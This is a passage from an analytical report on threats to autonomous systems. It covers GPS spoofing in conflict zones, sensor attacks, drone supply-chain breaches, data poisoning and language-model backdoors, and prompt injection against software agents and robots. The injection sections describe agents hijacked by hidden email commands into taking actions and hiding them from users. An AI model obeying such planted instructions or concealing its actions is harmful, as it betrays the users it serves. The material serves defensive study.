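Most spoofing researchers observe in the field is cruder than a carry-off attack. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps spoofing using the positions that airliners broadcast. An affected airliner's reported position jumps, often by a long way, and then traces a circle, a semicircle or even an eleven-sided polygon. The paper reports persistent spoofing in Russia, Myanmar, the India-Pakistan border area and the Middle East.

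The size and speed of the false tracks suggest what the intended targets are. In Russia the tracks are 2 to 11 km across, and those around Smolensk move at about 200 km/h, close to the cruising speed of a Shahed attack drone and far below an airliner's 900 km/h. In Myanmar most are less than 200 metres across, which would suit the small commercial drones that rebel forces fly. Lo and colleagues infer that the spoofers are mainly trying to stop drones and missiles. This is plausible but uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives the Smolensk speed as 200 knots (370 km/h), which would suit a faster target.

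Todd Humphreys, who took part in the 2012 drone test, thinks some of the interference has a different purpose. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), he argues that interference far from the front, such as from Russia's Kaliningrad exclave, is more likely to be offensive. He also argues that some techniques seem designed to disrupt Western aviation. Both explanations could be right in different places.

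SkAI, a company that monitors interference, counted more than 310,000 spoofed flights in 2024, peaking at 1,000 to 1,500 a day around May. A report by six European countries, cited by the Radionavigation Lab, gives almost 123,000 affected flights, but it covers radio interference in general, so the figures are not comparable.

*GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) presents SkAI's analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that spoofers first affected over the Black Sea. For many of these flights, the effects lasted after the false signal ended. Aircraft broadcast a code for how far their position might be wrong. A code of 7 means the error is within about 370 metres, and 0 means the aircraft can give no limit.

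| When the code recovered to 7 or higher | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| On leaving the affected area | About 74% |
| Later, over Europe | About 16% |
| Still at 0 on entering oceanic airspace | About 10% |

The last group, about 40 flights, had crossed Europe, a roughly three-hour journey, without regaining a reliable position and were heading for an area with no ground beacons. The analysis covers only one region and one type of flight, so 10 per cent is not a general failure rate. The aircraft's own equipment also generates the code, which estimates how reliable the position is but doesn't measure the actual error.

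Some aircraft use GPS to correct their inertial reference system, a fallback that tracks position from the aircraft's own motion. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* explains that a false GPS position makes the inertial system accumulate errors, while the software that combines the navigation inputs misinterprets the conflict between them. Jamming doesn't corrupt the inertial system this way, so losing GPS altogether may be less harmful than receiving a false position.

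On 21–23 January 2026, ships in the Black Sea reported false positions clustered around Novorossiysk and Sevastopol, often in circles, according to *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026). The true locations of the ships that appeared around Novorossiysk are still unclear. Investigating the consequences of spoofing is harder than mapping the signals. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) cites reports that link the 2025 grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea to suspected spoofing.

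### Drones diverted into the Baltic states

On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia crossed into Latvia and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks but injured nobody, and Latvia's defence minister resigned. Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" the drones, according to Höller (2026) in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes further cases, including a drone that a Romanian fighter jet shot down over Estonia on 19 May. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on a single night in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

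Jamming could also send a drone off course, because the drone would have to navigate by its own motion sensors. The Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* cites an estimate by Ukrainian electronic warfare specialists that weapons without satellite signals drift by around 2 km for every 100 km flown. At that rate, a drone would have to fly 2,000 km without satellite signals to drift 40 km. Ordinary drift is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Rēzekne incident, unless the drones' sensors were much less accurate than estimated. This supports the claim of spoofing but doesn't show that Russia chose Latvia as the destination.

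The location of the transmitters is also uncertain. A Lithuanian official told Reuters that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of 450 km, but didn't explain how the range was measured. Russia has frequently denied such accusations (Sytas, 2026, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*). Because of the Earth's curvature, that range is plausible only for high-flying aircraft. From a 50-metre mast, the line of sight extends about 440 km to an airliner at an altitude of 10 km, but only about 70 km to a drone at 100 metres. Rēzekne is more than 300 km from Kaliningrad, so if the drones flew low, the false signals must have come from somewhere else.

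Spoofing also affects people uninvolved in the war. In Klaipėda, a Lithuanian port 50 km from the Kaliningrad border, online bus timetables stop working when interference peaks because they rely on GPS to track the buses.

### Ukraine's Lima system

Ukraine also uses deception through Lima, a network of ground stations that transmit jamming and false satellite signals to divert Russian drones and missiles. The false position is often in Lima, Peru. *New York Times* reporters were following a car to see the antennas near Kyiv when its driver pulled over because the navigation system placed the car in Peru, according to RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026).

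A jump of 12,000 km is easy to detect, unlike the gradual offset in the drift calculation, but a weapon that detects it may still miss. If it rejects the false position, it has to rely on its motion sensors, and after 300 km without satellite signals it may miss by 6 km. If it accepts the position, it may turn sharply enough to break apart. Officers told the *Wall Street Journal* that false coordinates did this to a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile, in November 2025, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026).

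The commander of the unit that operates Lima also says that one of its signals loads wrong satellite data into a missile's receiver, where they remain long after the missile has left the area. Airliners spoofed over the Black Sea were similarly slow to recover, although that effect may have been accidental.

The best-known figure for Lima's success is 58 out of 59 Kinzhals. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026), the figure comes from the unit's commander and the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, and the manufacturer, Cascade Systems, also claims 58 successes. All three have an interest in reporting a high number. The army officer's figure counts only the times Ukraine used Lima against a Kinzhal, so it leaves out missiles that flew where Lima wasn't operating. Some missiles may also have missed for other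 reasons.

The claims for other weapons are more modest. Commanders told the *Wall Street Journal* that Lima stops 70 to 95 per cent of radio-guided drones in its area. The unit's commander told the *Kyiv Independent* that Iskander ballistic missiles, which used to land within 10 metres of their targets, have recently missed by 100 metres to more than a kilometre. A miss of 100 metres may save a single building, but in a city the missile can still hit another. Western and Ukrainian experts regard Lima as a cheap additional layer of defence that cannot entirely replace interceptor missiles. RNTF, a group that campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, warns that governments sometimes spread misinformation in wartime.

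### False laser and radar returns

An autonomous vehicle also has sensors for its surroundings and its own motion, and an attacker can imitate or disturb the physical signals each sensor responds to.

| Target | False input | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Laser pulses that resemble reflections | Objects that don't exist, missing objects, wrong vehicle position |
| Radar | Radio signals that resemble echoes | False or missing objects, wrong distance or direction |
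| Motion sensors | Sound or electromagnetic interference | False acceleration or rotation |
| Camera | Bright light, infrared light or lasers | Distorted image, wrong traffic light colour, wrong distance |
| Image recognition | Printed or projected patterns | Missed, misidentified or misplaced objects |

A lidar measures distance by timing reflections, so a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires registers as an object 15 metres away. Enough false pulses can create the outline of a car that isn't there, or hide a real object by masking its reflections. Many vehicles also compare lidar scans to estimate their own movement, so false returns can make their position estimates wrong.

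Researchers have made some models of lidar detect cars that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues report several limits on this attack. The attacker can cover only a narrow angle, and still has difficulty fooling modern sensors and robust detection software into seeing an object less than 5 metres away, where a vehicle would have to brake immediately. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, so that the sensor can reject pulses it didn't send. These measures make the attack harder, but researchers have since found attacks on the newer lidars too. Fog, heavy rain and snow weaken both the lidar and the attack.

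Ordinary objects such as cardboard and signs can mislead lidar software, so creating false returns doesn't always require a laser. In a physical test, Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car. The lidar software got the car's position wrong and the prediction software wrongly predicted that it would move, which led to hard braking. Unlike a laser, objects don't have to be aimed at a moving sensor, but they have to be in exactly the right places, and a position that works in a simulation may not work on a street.

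Automotive radar sends radio waves and measures the echoes. An attacker who imitates their pattern can add a false car or shift the apparent position of a real one. Hiding a real car is harder because the false signal has to be strong enough to overwhelm the receiver. All these attacks weaken with distance, and changing an object's apparent direction requires precise control. A radar that varies its frequencies at random is harder to imitate. Some attacks use a passive tag or patch that alters the reflection and needs no transmitter.

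An attacker can also distort a radar picture without interfering with the radar's signal. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes an experiment that directed electromagnetic interference at a ship's heading sensor, which the radar uses to orient its picture. The display jittered and swung, with distortion ranging from slight to extreme. The same thing happened with analogue and digital radars from different manufacturers. A trained officer would notice an error this conspicuous, but Wright notes that uncrewed ships are less able to recognise degraded sensors.

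### Sound that shakes motion sensors

The accelerometers and gyroscopes in small drones contain tiny masses that shift when the drone moves. Sound at the right pitch makes the masses vibrate, and the sensor registers the vibration as acceleration or rotation. Electromagnetic interference in the sensor's wiring can cause the same error. Drones are particularly vulnerable because they use these readings to stay upright.

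In another study covered by Zhang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues attacked a camera by combining a printed pattern with sound directed at the camera's stabiliser, which relies on motion sensors. The pattern alone didn't affect object detection, but adding the sound caused the software to make errors. An attacker could therefore leave the pattern in place and choose when to activate it. Shamsi and colleagues used powerful laser pulses to make a gyroscope vibrate, but only in a laboratory.

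A sound attack works outside a laboratory only if the source is close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it. Background noise, shielding and the way the sensor is mounted can weaken the effect. Some flight controllers also have a form of design diversity, with several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect the others.

### Light and patterns that mislead cameras

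Strong light can blind a camera. This is denial, because the software can tell that the image is unusable. Weaker or more selective light can deceive the software instead. Researchers have used lasers to make it misread traffic lights, and infrared light to make it detect objects that aren't there. Other attacks use strong light to distort the calculated distance to an object. In another test, a single torch at the roadside corrupted the map a vehicle was building as it drove.

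Many drones hold their position by tracking the ground with a downward-facing camera. If someone projects a pattern of light that appears not to move relative to the camera, the software underestimates the drone's movement and the drone drifts. The attack works best indoors or close to the ground. Attacks with light generally depend on conditions, since daylight washes out a projector's image and a laser has to stay aimed at a small lens on a moving vehicle.

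A neural network trained to recognise images may rely on details that people ignore, so a carefully chosen pattern can change how it classifies an object that a person still recognises. In the late 2010s, researchers used stickers to make networks misidentify stop signs. Later attacks hid cars and pedestrians from detectors, shifted the apparent position of objects and corrupted a vehicle's estimate of its own movement. Cao and colleagues made a physical object that both a camera and a lidar failed to detect, showing that different sensors don't necessarily fail independently.

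A pattern that works on one photograph often fails on the road, because the viewing angle, distance and light keep changing. Researchers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. This helps, but the pattern may still fail on some images. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success on each image, and the chances are independent, it succeeds on six images in a row only 53 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per image, it does so less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice, successive images resemble each other, so successes and failures tend to cluster. Many vehicles also track objects over time and can tolerate a few missed detections.

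These results are weak evidence about cars now on sale. Many of the attacks in the survey assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the recognition software, and versions without that knowledge usually perform worse. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against a system that combines sensors. Their survey also excludes cars that drive with a single end-to-end network, so its findings may not apply to them. A car may ignore an altered speed-limit sign if its map contains the correct limit, but one that relies on its camera alone can't make that comparison.

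## Corrupted software, models and instructions

Some threat vectors change an autonomous system's software, stored mission, neural network weights, or the instructions its language model follows. The system can then do the wrong thing even if its sensors work perfectly and its state estimate is right. Checking the residual rarely helps because it doesn't test whether the goal is right.

### Compromise before deployment

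Before a mission, technicians install firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware), calibrate sensors, and load the route and the geofence, a file that defines where the vehicle may go. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh warn that altered mission files could send a drone along an unsafe path or make it linger somewhere unnoticed. Some changes take effect only at a set time, possibly hours after the preflight checks.

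The tampered maintenance laptop is one way in. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe several others and the traces they tend to leave:

| Way in | What the attacker does | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | Installs altered firmware through a counterfeit adapter or rigged cable | New firmware version or start in recovery mode with no maintenance on record, start-up security warnings |
| Memory card or USB drive | Hides malware among update or mission files | Hidden files, file dates that disagree with the maintenance log |
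| Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Imitates a trusted network or offers a false update | Unknown networks, unexpected pairing attempts, update prompts outside scheduled maintenance |

Most of these traces can be detected only with a reliable record. For example, a change in a drone's firmware version is suspicious only if the log shows no servicing that day. A part that was already altered when the supplier delivered it is even harder to detect, because the owner may never have had a clean version to compare it with.

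### Attacks on drone suppliers

In November 2026, hackers breached Quantum Systems, a German company whose drones Ukraine and the German armed forces use. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they planted malware in updates for the company's QBase software. *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare* (Fadda, 2026) describes a compromised update server that tried to push a tampered file into the drones' mission-control software.

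The company said that the attack had failed and posed no risk, while Fadda calls it a rare public case of a successful attack on a defence supplier. Both could be right if the hackers got into the company's server but not into its customers' drones. The attack still disrupted the company's work, and the German military grounded the drones, as Paganini (2026) reported in *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack*. The military therefore lost the use of its drones for a time, whether or not the altered file ever ran.

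A malicious update from a genuine server gives fewer warning signs than a strange USB drive because it comes from the expected address, possibly on the expected day. The clearest sign is a difference between the file on the server and the one the developers built, and someone has to compare the two on a computer the hackers don't control.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that in July 2026 hackers seized infrastructure belonging to CubePilot, which makes flight controllers for drones. The seizure doesn't prove that anyone altered the firmware. But if several manufacturers use the same controller, one bad firmware file could affect all their drones (a common-mode failure).

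### Signed updates and routes

The usual defence against false updates is a digital signature. The developer computes a hash of the update and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The vehicle computes the hash of the file it receives, checks the signature against it with a matching public key, and rejects the file if they don't match. The public key can't create signatures, so someone who seizes the distribution server can block updates but can't forge one without the secret key.

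A signature provides no protection if the attacker has the signing key or alters the code before the developer signs it. An attacker can also send an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, unless the vehicle blocks installation of earlier versions. Signing doesn't catch the developer's own mistakes either. The defective update at Pendleton came from Amazon, so it would have passed a signature check.

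A signature on a route confirms who approved it, but not that the route is clear of cranes. The vehicle can catch some dangerous but validly signed routes by checking them independently, for example against a separately stored height limit.

A developer can also sign the weights of a neural network. The vehicle can then verify that its weights are the ones the developer released, but it cannot verify that the developer trained the network on sound data.

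### Poisoned training data

The Aerospace Corporation's hypothetical missile warning system, which learns from altered training data to dismiss real launches, is an example of *data poisoning*.

In a simplified example, a satellite warning system compares a heat signature with the 100 most similar examples in its training data and gives a warning if more than half are labeled "launch". It gives the warning if 90 have that label, but if an attacker changes 50 of those 90 to "false alarm", only 40 "launch" labels remain and the system dismisses the signal. A neural network adjusts its weights instead of counting labels, but false labels also push it toward dismissing launches. The error occurs even though the satellite's readings are correct and the software runs as its developers wrote it.

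The Aerospace Corporation's proposed remedy is to test the system on inputs with known answers. This works well against an error that affects many inputs. If poisoning makes the system miss 5 per cent of launches at random, a test on 100 recorded launches has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one miss. The operator must also know how many launches the system normally misses.

Such tests are much less effective against a *backdoor*, which produces wrong behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a pattern in an image. If the missile warning system dismissed only launches that came with a certain unusual flash, it would pass every test that didn't include the flash. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

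### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The rest, all of them at the smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

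The researchers tested for a backdoor by giving each model ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger, and measuring how unpredictable its output was. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
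| Poisoned documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of the text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues suggest that so few poisoned documents can affect large models because these models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by clean data. The rarity of the trigger may also help the attacker, since the model can't learn a different response to it from clean documents that never contain it.

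The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still scored about the same on standard tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

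These results don't establish that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in a specific situation may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The figure of 250 comes from language models, and a network that recognises missile launches in satellite data could need far more or far fewer examples.

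### Prompt injection in software agents

An attacker can sometimes change a language model's behaviour without altering its software or training data. A software agent built on such a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request, and the contents of emails, files and web pages as one sequence of tokens. The model is trained to give some parts more authority, but nothing in its structure stops it from following a command in a less trusted part, and *prompt injection* exploits this weakness. In the indirect form, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the command is in outside material.

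For example, an attacker hides a line in an email that tells the user's agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the line and forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses this example, notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

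*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, across 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

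Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8 per cent for agents that called tools such as email or home controls, 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and mouse, and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. The participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack, so Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But even at 0.5 per cent, an email sent to a thousand inboxes handled by agents would compromise about five of them.

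Attacks that worked on the most robust model were also the most likely to work on others. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and their success rate on the other models ranged from 44 to 81 per cent. Attacks that had succeeded against a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, not just in one company's product.

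Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark built from such competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2 per cent for the best model from another developer and between 24 and 53 per cent for most models. OpenAI has also trained its models against automated attacks. The success rate of one technique, which inserts fake reasoning for the model to continue, fell from above 95 per cent on GPT-5.1 to below 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attempts that used the same general technique succeeded only 4.3 per cent of the time in the competition, so rates from different tests aren't comparable.

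An attacker that adapts is harder to stop than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of them. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, the number fell to 18, and 2.05 per cent of all attempts succeeded. At that rate in every scenario, 200 attempts would have broken almost all 40. The successes must therefore have clustered in certain scenarios, so an agent can be much easier to hijack in some tasks than the average rate suggests. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Without probes, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released earlier, in only 7 scenarios.

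### Signs that give orders to robots

Some experimental robots use models that interpret both images and text to decide what to do. An attacker can give these robots instructions on a printed sign, much as hidden text in an email can instruct an AI assistant. This attack differs from placing stickers on a stop sign to make a network misidentify it, because the model reads the words correctly and then follows them.

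In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues designed signs to mislead models in several tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide whether to stop or proceed, and a search drone had to identify a police car. The researchers optimised the wording and colours on one set of images and tested the signs on another. They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had another vehicle in its path. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model made the decision the attacker wanted:

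| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL2.5 looks more resistant, but it often made the wrong decision even when there was no sign. In a flight simulator, GPT-4o always chose the clear roof when the cluttered one had no sign, but sent the drone to the cluttered roof in 92 per cent of runs when it had one. In the robot car test, the model's explanation included the danger of a collision but ended with the conclusion, based on the sign, that it was safe to proceed.

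*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attacks on a ground vehicle with a camera succeeded over 80 per cent of the time, despite changes in distance, lighting and the angle of the text.

The success of a misleading sign depends on how authoritative it appears. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes beside baskets that a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit into. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Stating the sorting rule explicitly made the models easier to mislead overall, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to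 overwrite.

The models' written explanations mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks. The researchers could therefore split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys.

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys if it mentions it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
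| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have similar totals for different reasons. GPT-4o mentions the notes less often but usually follows them when it does, so a more conspicuous note might be more dangerous to it.

Larger models may be more susceptible to text in a scene. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 general-purpose models to assess the risk for wearable devices such as smart glasses, and found that the larger ones were generally more susceptible. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the one that resisted the notes best, was among the most susceptible. Burbano and colleagues likewise think signs worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading.

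These experiments are only indirect evidence about robots in use. Samarakoon and colleagues tested the models on still photographs, without moving a robot arm. GPT-4o is more than two years old. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions. None of the experiments involved a commercial robotaxi or delivery drone, and this attack would not work on a vehicle whose planner doesn't take instructions from text.

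### Separating privileges

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3 per cent on Gemini but only to 6.7 per cent on GPT-4o. Having the same model check its plan in a separate query cut the rate to 2.9 and 4.1 per cent respectively. Blanking out all text in the image before it reached the model stopped every attack. But a robot with this filter couldn't read a medicine label or a warehouse shelf number, and a car couldn't read a temporary road sign.

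Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material away from the component that decides on actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the delivery date in a supplier's email. One component plans the task without access to the email. Another reads the email but can't use tools and can return only a date. A hidden command in the email to forward messages has no effect, because the component that reads it can't send anything.

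The attacker can still put a false date in the email, and the agent will book it. Separation also restricts agents whose job is to follow instructions they find, such as a coding agent that installs a program according to its manual. It offers even less protection to the landing drone. If the component that views the scene can return only "safe" or "unsafe", the attacker only needs to change that one word. A lidar check of whether the roof is flat and clear would be harder to mislead with a sign, because lidar measures distances and doesn't process text.

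## Degradation without an attacker

Autonomous systems also suffer lost signals, failed sensors and faulty software when nobody is attacking them. The Aerospace Corporation lists eight kinds of threat vector, and only cyberattack always involves an attacker. The other seven can happen by accident, and some have the same effects as jamming, spoofing or a malicious update.

### Space weather and satellite navigation

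Solar eruptions throw out charged particles, which can disturb the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons. These electrons delay satellite navigation signals, so a satellite seems further away than it is. The error in metres is

extra distance = 40.3 × N / f².

N is the number of free electrons in a column one square metre wide along the signal's path, and f is the frequency in hertz. If N is 10¹⁸, the error is about 16 metres at 1,575 MHz, the main GPS frequency, and about 27 metres at 1,228 MHz. A simple receiver subtracts a typical value for the delay. A better one receives both frequencies and calculates N from the difference in delay, but this fails if the electron density fluctuates so fast that the receiver loses track of the signal.

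In May 2024, the strongest solar storm in 20 years caused large GPS position errors across the United States. Younas found errors of up to 70 metres in the central states on 10 May and attributed the largest ones to rapid fluctuations and breaks in tracking (*Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, 2025). The data came from nearly 100 receivers fixed to the ground, so any apparent movement was an error (Live Science, *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*, 2025). The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and smaller errors continued for up to two days.

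The storm hit at the peak of planting season. GPS-guided tractors can steer to within a centimetre because a base station at a known location measures the current GPS error and sends them a correction. The correction is accurate only if the tractor's signals pass through conditions similar to those affecting the base station's, and the disturbances varied from place to place. Farmers reported tractors that veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops* describes smaller errors of 10 feet (3 m). A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media that all the tractors were shut down at the ends of the fields. The storm therefore affected some machines as jamming would and others as spoofing would.

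Castillo (2024) attributes the usual estimate of the cost of the May 10 GPS outage, $500 million in lost potential profit, to an economist at Kansas State University. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* cites a calculation, based on the 2011 season, that losing half a day of planting costs a farm $2,684. At that rate, about 186,000 farms would each have had to lose half a day to reach $500 million. The total is uncertain, because a farm lender quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* knew of scattered delays but no major disruptions. The economist, Terry Griffin, told Live Science that about 70 per cent of planted acres in the United States depend on GPS guidance, and that farmers no longer have the physical markers that used to guide them.

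A storm's wide reach makes it easier to warn users. *Understanding space weather to shield society* (2015) reports that ground stations monitoring satellite navigation can alert receivers when they need to switch to a backup, and that this worked well during the storms of October 2003.

### Particles that change stored data

Radiation can also affect a computer directly. Many memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a particle that strikes the chip can change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The harm depends on which bit changes. If a drone's computer has stored a height of 100 metres, flipping the smallest bit makes it 101, but flipping the bit worth 16,384 makes it 16,484. The chip may be undamaged, and the error disappears when the computer next overwrites the value. To detect such changes, designers add check bits or compare the results of several computers.

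On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" on its A320 family of airliners. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the warning followed an incident on a JetBlue flight and applied to a large part of a fleet of about 6,000 jets. European regulators ordered airlines to replace certain flight-control computers before the next flight, according to Ewing.

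Tom's Hardware attributes the failure to a rare interaction between hardware and software, and says the fix is to return to a configuration known to work. If restoring older software is enough, the newer version had probably weakened the protection against corrupted data, which would make human error a cause along with space weather. Airbus was still investigating how the failure had happened when it issued the warning.

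### Debris, drift and worn parts

Orbital debris does damage through its speed. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a one-gram fragment at 10 km per second has

½ × 0.001 × 10,000² = 50,000 joules,

as much as a one-tonne car at 36 km/h. In August 2016, a particle a few millimetres across hit a solar panel on Sentinel-1A, a European radar satellite. It damaged an area about 40 cm wide, slightly reduced the satellite's power and altered its orbit a little. Engineers confirmed the damage with an onboard camera, and the satellite kept working. A larger fragment could have destroyed it.

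Sensors drift slowly as materials age, dirt builds up and electrical properties change, so their readings gradually move away from the true value. Argo is an international fleet of about 4,000 robotic ocean floats. From about 2015, a growing number of them reported salinity values that were too high. The faulty sensors were of the same make and drifted in the same direction, so averaging their readings didn't remove the error. Scientists found it by comparing the floats with independent measurements. Like a slow spoofing attack, such drift would be unlikely to trigger an alarm that checks each residual (the difference between a measured value and its predicted value).

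Components can also break outright. NASA's Kepler space telescope aimed itself with four spinning wheels and needed at least three for its original mission, a search for planets around other stars. One wheel failed in July 2012 and another in May 2013, which ended that mission. Engineers then used the pressure of sunlight to help the two remaining wheels steady the telescope, and it observed other parts of the sky until 2018.

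### Accidental interference and human error

Electronic equipment can jam satellite navigation when it leaks radio energy at the frequencies navigation signals use. IATA names a malfunctioning television station as one possible source. In 2001, boats in the harbour of Moss Landing, California, lost GPS, and investigators traced the interference to amplifiers in ordinary television antennas on nearby boats. The televisions worked, so the owners had no reason to suspect the antennas.

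Buildings can have an effect closer to spoofing. If a satellite signal bounces off a wall and travels 30 metres further than the direct path, a receiver that tracks the reflection overestimates its distance from the satellite by 30 metres. The signal is genuine, so checking a digital signature would not reveal the error.

Human error caused the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A program on the ground calculated the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. Although the thrusters worked correctly, the errors added up over the nine-month journey, and the spacecraft passed about 57 km above Mars instead of the planned 226 km.

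### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

The last kind on the list is unintended actions by intelligent systems. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones.

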